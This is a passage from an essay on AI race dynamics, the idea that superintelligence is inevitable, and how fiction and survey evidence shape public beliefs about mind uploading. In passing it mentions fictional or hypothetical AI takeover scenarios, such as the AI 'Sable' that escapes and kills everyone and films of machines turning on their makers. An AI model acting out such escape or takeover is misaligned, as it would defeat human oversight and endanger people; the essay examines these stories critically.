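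Three proposals in the US Congress would go beyond voluntary promises. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a company before it released anything. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would not take effect until mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects machines to surpass the best human AI researchers before then. None of the three proposals would impose the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

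Politicians who favour a slowdown would probably find some public support, since surveys generally show that more Americans are concerned about AI than excited by it. That concern could grow into the kind of public dislike that Maas thinks would help restraint. But someone can be concerned about AI without wanting a ban, or without being willing to give up much for slower development.

### Can belief in inevitability make itself true?

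When the risk in Grace's game is 50 per cent, each rival should copy the other, so A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks there is a chance q that B will build, A's expected payoff is −1 − 5q from building and −10q from halting. Building is better whenever q is above 20 per cent. Two rivals who would both prefer that both halt will therefore race if each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will build. Each will then see the other building and conclude that the race was inevitable.

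Bank runs happen in the same way. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Their prediction would have been false if they had stayed calm.

Belief in inevitability can also speed up a race by attracting people to it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" by joining Mechanize as software engineers. Drago thinks the company wants people to share its view because talented researchers are scarce and could work on something else. An engineer who believes the technology will arrive anyway can take the job without feeling responsible for what the technology does. Voters and politicians who believe the same have little reason to support a treaty.

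Drago adds that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything about it. That isn't quite fair, because someone can think a thing is bound to happen and still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people can hasten or delay automation. But a delay matters a great deal if researchers can use it to make the machines safer, and "inevitable" is a misleading word for something that people could put off by decades. Grace has noticed that people who worry about AI also often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

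None of this shows that a joint halt would work. If competition is as strong as Vinge thought, people who believe in restraint will lose to people who don't. But nobody has tested whether the leading companies and governments would keep a halt that they could verify. Some of the people who call a halt impossible would themselves have to agree to it. Amodei, for example, says that a pause is infeasible, which is partly a prediction about what his own company will do.

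## How does fiction make the case for uploading and superintelligence?

Barnett and colleagues gave reasons for thinking that full automation is inevitable, and readers can check them. A novelist can decide, without giving any reasons, that uploading works, that nothing could have stopped the singularity or that everyone is happier afterwards. Readers accept this because they want to know what happens next, and some may finish the book feeling that such a future is possible, certain or good without having read an argument for it.

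### Showing a machine that works

Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, explains how films can make the case for a new technology. He uses the term "diegetic prototype" for an invention that exists only in the world of a film's story (its diegesis), where the characters treat it as an ordinary working object. A successful prototype persuades audiences that people need the technology, that it is benevolent and that it works.

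His opening example is *Threshold*, a 1981 film about the first permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who had invented a real one, designed the film's version and was one of its 11 medical consultants. Early in the film, a man waits for a donor heart, which his body rejects, so viewers see why surgeons want an alternative. The surgeon and the inventor assure a young woman that she will be the "same person" with a mechanical heart. When the surgeon switches it on, viewers hear a faint whirring and see a close-up of blood flowing through it. A little over 14 months after the film's release, surgeons put Jarvik's heart into a living patient.

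"San Junipero", a 2016 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, has all three elements. Two young women, Yorkie and Kelly, meet in a nightclub in a seaside town in 1987. Viewers learn much later that the town is a computer simulation where old people can visit and the dead can live. Yorkie has great need of it because her real body has been paralysed for forty years. In the simulation she dances and falls in love, and the system never goes wrong. Kelly at first intends to die without being uploaded, as her husband did, because their daughter died before the town existed. She eventually changes her mind, and the episode ends with shots of the couple dancing and the servers that run the simulation.

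The episode makes uploading seem possible and good, but it had much less evidence to draw on than *Threshold*, since researchers had already tested Jarvik's heart in animals. Kirby reserves the term "diegetic prototype" for technologies whose advocates want to see them built, whereas the episode's writer, Charlie Brooker, mainly wanted to prove that *Black Mirror* could be hopeful. Kirby contrasts these prototypes with "speculative scenarios", such as a manned trip to the centre of the Earth, which film-makers make look plausible even though they know it's impossible. Uploading is somewhere between the two, because nobody knows whether it can be done, but viewers watching Kelly and Yorkie dance can't tell which kind of fiction they are seeing.

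Kirby's work also counts against the view that technology is inevitable. He points out that public indifference, fear or a lack of money can stop an invention, which is why inventors advise film-makers.

### Is the upload the same person?

The surgeon's promise in *Threshold* is easy to believe because hardly anyone thinks a person is her heart, but philosophers disagree about whether she would be the same person after uploading. "San Junipero" avoids the question by having Kelly visit the town every week while she is alive. She goes home afterwards and remembers it, so when she dies and stays for good, it looks like moving to a place she already knows. No scene shows the old woman awake in her chair while a younger Kelly dances without her. Such a scene might lead viewers to ask what Chalmers asked about BioDave and DigiDave.

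In Charlie Brooker's Black Mirror episode "White Christmas" (2014), a rich woman called Greta pays for a digital copy of her mind, a "cookie", to run her house. The copy wakes up believing she is Greta, then learns that the original Greta is still alive and regards her as an appliance. When the copy refuses to work, a technician makes her experience six months of solitude in a few seconds, after which she begs for something to do. In another part of the story, a police officer leaves a murderer's copy running at 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day.

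"White Christmas" makes uploading seem as possible as "San Junipero" does, but horrible. It also shows that the copy is somebody new, at least while the original is alive. Both episodes use human actors to suggest that the copy has feelings. In "White Christmas", the same actress plays Greta and her cookie, so viewers see terror on a human face. Bekkers and Ciaunica would say that an unconscious mimic could look just as frightened. That may be right, but it is very hard to keep in mind while watching.

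In written fiction, the word "I" can suggest that an upload is still the same person, as casting the same actress can on film. An upload who says "I remember my mother's kitchen" is claiming to be the child who stood in it, and a reader who follows her for 300 pages will probably stop noticing the claim. But a mere replica would say the same thing. The narrator's account isn't evidence of whether she is the original person or a replica, because the author made up her memories.

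In *Permutation City* (1994), by the Australian novelist Greg Egan, Paul Durham wakes to find that he is a Copy, a simulation of a man who has scanned his own brain. The original Durham experiments on him by having a computer calculate the moments of his life in a scrambled order while he counts aloud, and the Copy notices nothing odd. Durham concludes that a mind needs only the right pattern of states, in whatever order and wherever they occur. He later decides, correctly in the novel, that it doesn't even need a computer, because the pattern can be found in dust scattered throughout the universe.

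This is the patternist view at its most extreme, and Egan makes it feel like a laboratory result. But Durham's experiment couldn't settle the question outside the novel. If a scrambled program produced the same counting, a patternist would say that the experience felt normal, and an opponent would say that there was no experience. Readers know which is true only because Egan tells them what the Copy experiences. The novel also doesn't promote uploading, since many of its Copies choose to shut themselves down soon after waking.

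In Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me", from the collection *Axiomatic* (1995), everybody has a small computer, the jewel, implanted in the head in childhood. It learns to imitate the brain, and a separate device corrects it whenever the two disagree. In adulthood, most people have surgeons remove the brain and let the jewel take over. Shortly before his operation, the narrator finds that his body has stopped obeying him. The correcting device has failed, the jewel's thoughts no longer match the brain's, and he realises that he is the jewel. The surgeons then throw away the brain, along with whoever was in it, and the narrator takes over the body without anyone else ever finding out.

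Until then, most readers will have assumed that the narrator was the man with the brain. The story makes the technology seem workable, but it also suggests that millions of satisfied customers could be wrong about having survived. It is the best fictional illustration of the point that uploads would insist they were the same people whether or not they were.

### Starting after the singularity

A story that begins after the singularity can make it seem certain. In Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters travel into the far future inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stands still, and come out to find that almost everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century. Some blame a war or an alien invasion, and others think that humanity became something greater. The main plot is a murder mystery, so readers wonder who the killer is and accept the disappearance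 as part of the setting. Vinge's 1993 essay gives reasons for expecting the singularity but says only that it will happen "if" it can, whereas in the novel it has already happened.

Vinge wanted to write about ordinary people having adventures in a distant future, which is difficult if superintelligences run everything by then. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he therefore invented a law of nature that allows minds greater than ours to exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy. Humans who go there wake one that destroys whole civilisations. The novel makes superintelligence seem unattractive but hard to avoid, because only the invented law keeps it out of the rest of the galaxy. In reality, more ordinary things might prevent it, such as a treaty or a shortage of money.

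*Accelerando* (2005), by the British novelist Charles Stross, follows three generations of one family through the singularity, starting with Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away. His daughter Amber sends an uploaded copy of herself to another star in a tiny spacecraft. On her return, the copy meets Sirhan, the grown son of the Amber who stayed behind. By then machines have turned much of the solar system into computers. Between scenes, a narrator calmly reports how much computing power the solar system has reached. The figure always rises, and nothing the characters do affects it.

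Amber's copy also discovers that an alien civilisation has turned its own planets into computers, which makes this look like the normal fate of intelligent life. Kirkus Reviews called the thinking matter she finds "the inevitable byproduct of the Singularity". That description fits the novel, but Stross invented the aliens, and no real civilisation is known to have done this.

### A dragon and a hero

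Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) is the clearest attempt to show that one of these futures would be good. A dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. Nobody can hurt it, so the kingdom organises trains to deliver the victims on time, and wise men say that being eaten gives life its meaning. Then some engineers realise that they could build a missile. After years of delay they fire it and kill the dragon, but a last trainload of people has already gone to the mountain. The king is overcome with grief for everyone who would have lived if his people had started sooner.

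The dragon stands for ageing. Much like the reversal test, the fable is very good at exposing the mistake of praising something bad because it seems unavoidable. It also makes the harm of delay vivid, since readers can picture the trains. But it works so well only because Bostrom has removed most of the difficulties. The dragon does nobody any good, and the missile threatens only the dragon. If the engineers had warned that the missile had a one in five chance of killing everyone in the kingdom, the king would have faced the problem in Bostrom's 2026 paper, and hurrying would no longer have been the obvious choice. This makes the fable a poor argument for superintelligence, though it is a good one for medical research into ageing.

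Zoltan Istvan, who later ran for US president as a transhumanist, makes the case much less subtly in *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013). Its hero, the philosopher Jethro Knights, holds that anyone who loves life should try to live for ever, and that a transhumanist must protect his own existence above all else. He gathers scientists on a floating city, defeats the navies sent against him and takes over the world. His chief opponent is a preacher who supports terrorist attacks on researchers. Istvan makes Knights's cause seem good by letting him win every argument and battle, mostly against fools and villains.

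The plot also weakens the claim that any of this is inevitable. If radical life extension were coming anyway, Knights would not need to conquer anyone. His methods also contradict the Transhumanist Declaration, which favours wide personal choice. A reader could easily finish the book more enthusiastic about longevity research but also more afraid of the people who want it.

### Stories that warn

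Uploading in fiction goes wrong at least as often as it goes well. Cave (2020), in *AI*, a chapter on stories about uploading, starts with the non-fiction of Moravec and Kurzweil and concludes that science fiction is a particularly important place for criticising promises like theirs. He concentrates on what he calls the problems of identity, stability and substrate, which fit the works discussed here well. Egan's jewel raises the problem of identity. The problem of stability might cover Peer, a Copy in *Permutation City* who lets a program change his passions at random and spends years happily carving thousands of table legs. The problem of substrate arises because every upload depends on a machine that somebody else may control.

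That last problem is the subject of "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article. It describes MMAcevedo, the first working scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a young researcher, allowed colleagues to make the scan in 2031. It is cooperative and easy to copy, so people all over the world start it up, put it to work and delete it. The article records how long the scan works before it deteriorates and how best to motivate it, in the tone of a technical manual. It mentions in passing that Acevedo came to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life.

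The story has no villain and no scene of cruelty. Readers have to work out for themselves that a friendly, excited man wakes up millions of times, eager to learn how much time has passed, and is put to work until he deteriorates or somebody deletes him. The flat style also makes uploading seem very plausible, because encyclopedias don't usually describe things that don't exist. A warning about uploading therefore has to portray it as a technology that works, just as an advertisement would, and differs only in whether it presents uploading as desirable.

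Kirby sees disaster films in a similar way. He told the Walker Art Center that they resemble the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge what will happen unless he changes. Such a warning makes sense only if people can still change the outcome, so it is quite different from a claim of strong inevitability.

Qntm wrote in 2022 that "Lena" is really about an existing appetite for workers who have no rights and whom nobody has to see, rather than about uploading. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, compares the story's brain scan with generative AI. *Lena, or the road not taken* points out that nobody can upload a brain, while today's AI already matches or exceeds fictional uploads at many of their jobs, such as writing reports and software. "Lena" therefore looks less likely as a forecast than it did in 2021, but it is still nearly as relevant as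 a story about what people might do to a mind they could copy for free.

### Stross against his own readers

Stross's *Accelerando* is the best-documented case of readers taking from a novel a belief that its author rejects. He complained that its readers kept writing to him as though he were a zealous believer in the singularity. He summed up his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" in his 2011 reply, *Three arguments against the singularity*.

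Stross's first argument is that people are unlikely to build a machine with a human kind of mind. Human intelligence evolved to help our species survive, and much of what comes with it would be useless in a machine. People don't want a self-driving car to argue about the destination, for example. He expected machines that respond to our needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Conscious machines would also raise the question of whether switching one off was murder, and governments might restrict the research for that reason.

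Stross's second argument concerns uploading, which he thought was not obviously impossible. But uploading would contradict the belief in an immortal soul, so he expected a terrible religious conflict before it became common. He also thought the body would be harder to simulate than the mind. Even if uploading worked, uploads might do badly among programs designed for computers. He borrowed Moravec's comparison of a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The third argument is about whether we already live in a simulation, which Stross thought nobody inside one could disprove.

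He admitted that he couldn't prove any of these things impossible. He concluded only that it would be unwise to live as if they were going to arrive in his lifetime.

The first argument has held up worst. Developers have built systems that surpass experts at some kinds of research without copying human drives, so it was never much of an obstacle that a machine has no use for those drives. And only a few people need to want a machine with a will of its own for someone to build it. One reader replied to Stross that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one tomorrow. The argument about bodies looks much stronger now that biologists have found how much of a fly's behaviour depends on circuits outside its brain.

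Readers who thought Stross believed in the singularity were not entirely careless. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* quotes an interview from the time of publication in which he took advanced nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century "as a given" and saw no practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. Those views are close to a belief in the singularity, though they don't amount to one.

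The form of *Accelerando* hides how badly things turn out. Charles Stross, posting online as cstross, insisted that the novel is not optimistic, because by the end "our entire species is extinct", surviving only as simulations or memories. Yet the characters keep their names and their quarrels to the last chapter, and there is a child to look after. Whether the novel is about humanity's survival or its extinction depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Most readers will have settled that question without noticing, around the time Amber's copy boards the spacecraft, and anyone who thinks it is the same person will read the ending as a family's narrow escape.

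In AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, an interview from twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, Stross says he took many of the book's ideas from the Extropians' email list. He believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same list for his books. If so, a reader who finished *Accelerando* in 2005 and then found similar predictions in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had not found independent support for them, because both writers drew on the same list.

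In a 2023 talk called *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, Stross extended the complaint from his own readers to billionaires, who he said were building things that authors had meant as warnings. He also called science-fiction authors "terrible guides to the future." According to Boucher and McAvan (2026), the general view is that technology billionaires have misread dystopias as utopias. Stross's own explanation gives novelists less credit. He calls them entertainers who write to amuse an audience, and says in a passage quoted in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...* that "any foresight is strictly coincidental."

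### Why a story is not evidence

Yudkowsky gave a general version of this warning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he tried to talk about advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films more like history than prophecy, as if somebody on another planet had built an intelligent machine and it had led to a nuclear war.

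Yudkowsky had also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody once remarked that Vinge didn't seem to think linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Blumenthal didn't exist, so there was no fact about what his hardware could do. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

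Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a forecaster can give one outcome a probability of 30 per cent and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to choose whether the hero carries a sword or a crowbar. Each extra detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten happening is only about 11 per cent.

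He also puts this in terms of bits of evidence, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking out a future as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. Someone with 98 bits would have four candidates left and could sensibly ask whether this was the right one. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all the work of gathering that evidence. Even a person who answers no has let a scriptwriter choose the question, and will go on to talk about wars between humans and robots when there may be no war at all.

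The need for a good story also biases which futures fiction shows. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody films the sudden extinction of humanity with no warning and no heroes, though it may be more likely than a war that people win. Turner and Schneider (2020) describe what the historian Michael Bess calls the "Jetsons Fallacy", after the cartoon family of the future who live among clever robots but have the same brains as us. Writers need characters their audience can understand, so fiction probably shows too few enhanced people as well as too few swift disasters.

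Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices can be some evidence of what the author thinks. The case of *Accelerando* suggests that this evidence is often very weak, because its readers wrongly inferred from the novel that Stross believed in the singularity.

### What stories are good for

Philosophers also invent cases, and Chalmers's Dave is as fictional as Greta. Nobody accuses Chalmers of generalising from Dave, because he uses the case only to test whether a person's beliefs about survival are consistent. The case doesn't have to be likely for that purpose, and it can't show that uploading will happen or that DigiDave would be conscious.

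Fiction is often a forceful way to show people what they value. The *Black Mirror* episodes "San Junipero" and "White Christmas" use much the same technology, but one seems like heaven and the other like hell. The difference is that Kelly decides for herself whether to stay, whereas Greta's copy can't leave, control how fast time passes for her, or complain to anyone. Even if nobody ever uploads a mind, a viewer who loved one episode and hated the other has learned that control over the machine matters to them at least as much as whether uploading works.

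An author can rig a thought experiment, as Bostrom did when he gave the king a missile with no risks. Readers can check for this by changing one detail and seeing whether they still react the same way. If Kelly's body had gone on living in the nursing home, lonely and bewildered, while her copy danced, the last scene would be much less happy. The happy ending therefore depends on a detail that engineers might not be able to provide.

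A novel can also show what follows from somebody else's assumptions. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends Stross's book to people who expect AI to develop gradually and something like an ordinary economy to carry on. The essayist thinks such a world is unlikely, but wants those who expect it to look at it in detail, decade by decade. They might notice that a future they thought fairly pleasant has no obvious place for people with unmodified brains. Reading the novel this way can reveal consequences of their forecast that they hadn't considered, though it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

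Yudkowsky still uses stories too. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes and kills everyone, which he and Soares present as one way things could go, not as a prediction. The AI Futures Project went further in *AI 2027* by putting dates and quantities into its scenario, so the group could later grade it against events. *Accelerando* can't be graded that way, and Stross never asked for it to be.

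A single scenario can still dominate a reader's imagination, even when it is honestly labelled. The novelist Karl Schroeder, in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), describes how professional forecasters try to prevent this. They write scenarios in sets, usually of four, to explore different futures and avoid being surprised by what happens. Schroeder contrasts these sets with the "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. Someone who has read only *Accelerando* may have acquired a default future. Also reading "Lena", Egan and a novel in which uploading and superintelligence never work would prepare them better.

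## Does fiction change what people believe?

People who like science fiction tend to approve of mind uploading more than other people do. Researchers have found this several times, in the United States and Finland, but they have not shown that the fiction causes the approval. The link may be different for superintelligence, because the films about it that people remember best show machines that turn on their makers.

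### What American viewers think of uploading

In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, with quotas for age, gender, race, education, income and region. Their average support for developing the technology was 1.72 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), a little below the midpoint. When asked how likely people were to develop it, they gave an average rating of 1.76 on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely), a little above the midpoint.

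Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, on a scale from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step up the scale was associated with 0.27 more points of support, after controlling for age, education, politics, religion, total screen time, interest in science news and other factors. Someone who watched nearly every day would therefore score about 0.8 points higher than someone who hardly ever watched. But frequent viewing was not directly associated with believing that uploading would happen.

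Absorption in the stories showed the opposite pattern. For each extra point of absorption, on a scale from 0 to 3, belief that people would develop uploading was 0.09 points higher, but support was not detectably higher. Psychologists call mental and emotional absorption in a story "narrative transportation". They expect it to make stories more persuasive, partly because absorbed viewers are less inclined to think of counterarguments.

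The researchers estimated that watching science fiction raised belief by 0.06 points per step through absorption. That effect is small, and the evidence for it is fragile. The margin of error runs from 0.001 to 0.13, which only just excludes zero. The researchers also gave an absorption score of zero to anyone who rarely watched science fiction, so the score partly measures watching. The direct and indirect effects of watching combined were too small to distinguish from no effect.

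Interest in science news was a better predictor than fiction. Each additional point of interest, again on a scale from 0 to 3, was associated with 0.42 more points of support for uploading and 0.29 more points of belief that it would happen.

### A scientist uploads himself

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which 952 people read a short story based on Moravec's version of gradual replacement. In the story, a scientist sends tiny machines into his brain to replace the neurons. When the machines finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did".

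The next table shows how many points approval rose or fell, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point on three other seven-point scales. (The American study measured disapproval, so the table reverses its signs.)

| Participants | Number | Interest in science fiction | Concern with purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | 268 | +0.10 | −0.25 | – |
| Finnish library visitors | 160 | +0.24 | −0.27 | – |
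| Finnish library visitors | 221 | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Finnish students | 303 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In the first Finnish study, the keenest science-fiction fan would score about 1.4 points higher than someone with no interest in the genre. In the American study, the gap would be only 0.6 points. Laakasuo and colleagues call science fiction a strong predictor. That is fair for the Finnish library visitors, but among the students, all three factors together explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in approval.

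"Purity" here means a moral concern with decency and chastity. The questions about sexual disgust included one about how people would feel if they overheard strangers having sex. People who worried about germs were no more likely than others to condemn the scientist, so concern about contamination from the tiny machines in his blood doesn't explain the result. In an interview for *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021), Laakasuo said the team had found the link with sexual disgust "over and over again" but couldn't explain it.

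The researchers also randomly varied whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, whether his heart kept beating afterwards, and whether the story described how he felt after the transfer. None of these details made a detectable difference. But every version said that he woke up, and a few sentences about his feelings may have much less effect than a whole novel.

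### Fear of death, souls and scheming

In the larger library study, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, by 0.15 points for each point of anxiety. This link became too weak to be sure of once the researchers controlled for disgust. They also report that people who condemn suicide approved more, and infer that readers saw uploading as a way to stay alive. However, they describe high scores on the suicide scale as meaning acceptance of suicide. If that is right, people who were more accepting of suicide approved more.

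In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave much the same story to 1,007 English-speaking adults to test whether uploading appeals to callous people, who might use it to gain power. Approval correlated with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative kind of selfishness (0.18), and with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several (0.26). It correlated negatively with sexual disgust (−0.32).

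Taken alone, a correlation of 0.18 means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in approval (0.18² = 0.032), so most people who approve of uploading are not highly Machiavellian. The researchers had predicted before collecting data that psychopathy would be the important trait. They tried Machiavellianism after that link proved weak, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. They also left interest in science fiction out of this analysis, so the study can't show whether it matters more or less than personality. Laakasuo told Dolan that the study was not about people who call themselves transhumanists.

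The same 1,007 people also answered questions about life after death. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) found that average approval of mind uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed there is no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers, just below the neutral point of 4. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that someone who already expects to live on, in heaven or through a legacy, has less use for a technological substitute.

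Religion in general predicts attitudes to uploading less reliably. It was associated with disapproval in the 2018 American study, but the larger 2024 American survey found no link between the importance of religion in people's lives and their support for uploading. Beliefs about the soul may matter more than how religious people are.

### Do stories make people sympathetic?

These studies compare people who like science fiction with people who don't, which can mislead. Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 love technology, and that 60 per cent of them watch science fiction and 60 per cent support uploading. Among the other 500, both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose too that watching science fiction has no effect on anyone's opinion.

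There would then be 400 viewers (300 technology lovers and 100 others), of whom 200 (50 per cent) would support uploading. Of the 600 people who don't watch, 200 (33 per cent) would also support it. A survey would show much more support for uploading among viewers, although no film had changed anyone's mind.

The 2024 survey paper acknowledges that its data cannot show what causes what. It considers it implausible that many people have views about uploading strong enough to determine what they watch. That is probably true, but a general liking for technology could explain both what people watch and their support for uploading. The result for science news fits this explanation, since people who love technology are likely to follow news about it. But among people with the same interest in science news, viewers were still more favourable, so a liking for technology may not be the whole explanation.

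Another reason for doubt is that so many of the stories are warnings. If audiences simply absorbed the message, we might expect heavy viewers to oppose uploading. Even a frightening film may make people more comfortable with an idea by showing a machine that works, or the people who enjoy such films may never have been likely to be put off. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked respondents what they had watched.

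### Disasters are easier to imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use fiction when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very good future and a very bad one, however unlikely, and to say separately what they expected to happen.

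Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Some described a bad future just by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, assuming the interviewer would know the rest. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Students found good futures much harder to imagine. They hoped for better health care or safer streets but could seldom describe a society that had them. Many imagined homes where machines did the cleaning, which is hardly different from the present. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of hopeful stories.

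They may be right, but disasters could also be easier to describe because everybody knows what a burning city looks like, while people disagree about what a good society would be. To show that films cause the gap, researchers would have to compare these students with people who grew up with different films, or give some students hopeful stories and see whether the gap narrowed.

Most of the students did not treat the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. Most of the others saw some truth in it but thought it greatly exaggerated, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films so unfairly negative. So a film can supply the first picture that comes to people's minds without determining what they expect. People may also find it easier to dismiss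 a danger that looks like the plot of a film.

This is compatible with the finding that fans approve of uploading, because the interviews were about AI and robots, and most of the students weren't fans. Someone can also support a technology while finding its failures easier to picture than its benefits.

### Showing people the story

Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, came closer to testing the effect of fiction. They built a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. The 128 participants took an average of 71 minutes each to go through the site and answer the questions. Thirty-eight per cent said they would upload if their bodies were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a survey from 2020.

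The clips may not explain the increase, because the two surveys covered different people several years apart. With samples this small, a difference of about 12 percentage points could also be chance. Thornton and colleagues note that they could not afford a control group. They also found in the 2020 survey that science-fiction fans were more favourable to uploading, as the Finnish researchers had.

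Their participants did not simply adopt the characters' opinions. In *Soma*, the uploaded Simon says that he is a direct continuation of his old self and that no longer being strictly human doesn't trouble him. Most participants said it would trouble them, and only a minority thought they would be a direct continuation of themselves. 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy. The greatest attraction of uploading was being there for loved ones after death, and the greatest worry was mental abuse or torture. Like the transhumanists in the Terasem survey, the participants preferred a physical body to life in a virtual world.

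In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues report an experiment that can show cause and effect, though it was about robots. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he is building a time machine, and has no robots. Random assignment should make technology lovers about equally common in both groups, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the films.

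Students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a service robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not detectably more willing to use such a robot, with a difference of 0.16 points immediately afterward and 0.12 after two weeks. With so few students, the true effect on willingness could have been moderately positive or slightly negative.

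Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film made the idea of a robot clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own values better, and those students were more willing to use one. The evidence for the first step is good because students were randomly assigned to films. The evidence for the later steps is correlations between students' answers, which have the same weakness as the surveys. A student who already liked robots might have found the idea both clearer and more appealing.

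They also describe experiments by other researchers in which people used facts from a story to answer questions about the real world. People relied on the story less when its setting was fantastic. If the same is true of fiction about uploading, readers may be more cautious about a fact from a novel set in space than one set in a hospital.

### An experiment on uploading

Researchers could settle much of this by testing uploading in the same way, with more people and better comparisons. A few weeks beforehand, they would ask participants about uploading, among questions on other subjects so that the purpose was not obvious. They would then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

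- a hopeful story about uploading, such as "San Junipero"
- a bleak one, such as "White Christmas"
- a factual documentary about uploading
- a drama that has nothing to do with it.

If both the hopeful and the bleak story raised support compared with the unrelated drama, simply seeing the technology work might be enough to raise it. If the hopeful story raised support and the bleak one lowered it, the message would matter. Comparing the stories with the documentary would show whether a story has more effect than plain information. Ideally each group would include several films, since the result might otherwise depend on one actor's strong performance.

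Afterwards, the researchers would ask separately whether uploading could work, whether it would happen even if most governments tried to prevent it, and whether it would be good. They would ask again six months later.

Researchers would need about 1,600 people, 400 in each of four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.27 points on the American survey's scale of support. With groups of 28, like those in the robot experiment, the change would have to be about one point for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

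Even this would measure only the effect of one evening's viewing. A lifetime of science fiction might have a much larger effect, or people might stop noticing the message. To find out, researchers could survey the same people every year and check whether those who start watching more science fiction become more favourable to uploading afterwards.

### Which beliefs does fiction seem to move?

The best evidence concerns whether people find uploading desirable. Fans of science fiction are more favourable to uploading in every study that has checked, although the size of the difference varies and a liking for technology may explain much of it. Questions about a respondent's own life or death also measure something different from questions about a fictional scientist, because a respondent can think the scientist did nothing wrong without wanting to follow his example.

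There is much less evidence on whether fiction changes people's beliefs about what is possible. Viewers who become absorbed in science fiction are slightly more likely to think that people will develop uploading, but that survey question doesn't separate whether it can be done from whether anyone will do it. The robot experiment suggests that a film can make a technology easier to understand, and people may find it easier to believe in something they can picture, but nobody has tested this for uploading.

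None of these studies measured whether people thought uploading or superintelligence was inevitable. Someone who calls uploading "very likely" may still think a government could ban it. The Budapest students could easily describe a machine takeover, but most did not expect one to happen as it does in the films. Fiction about superintelligence therefore seems to influence what people fear more than what they think must happen.

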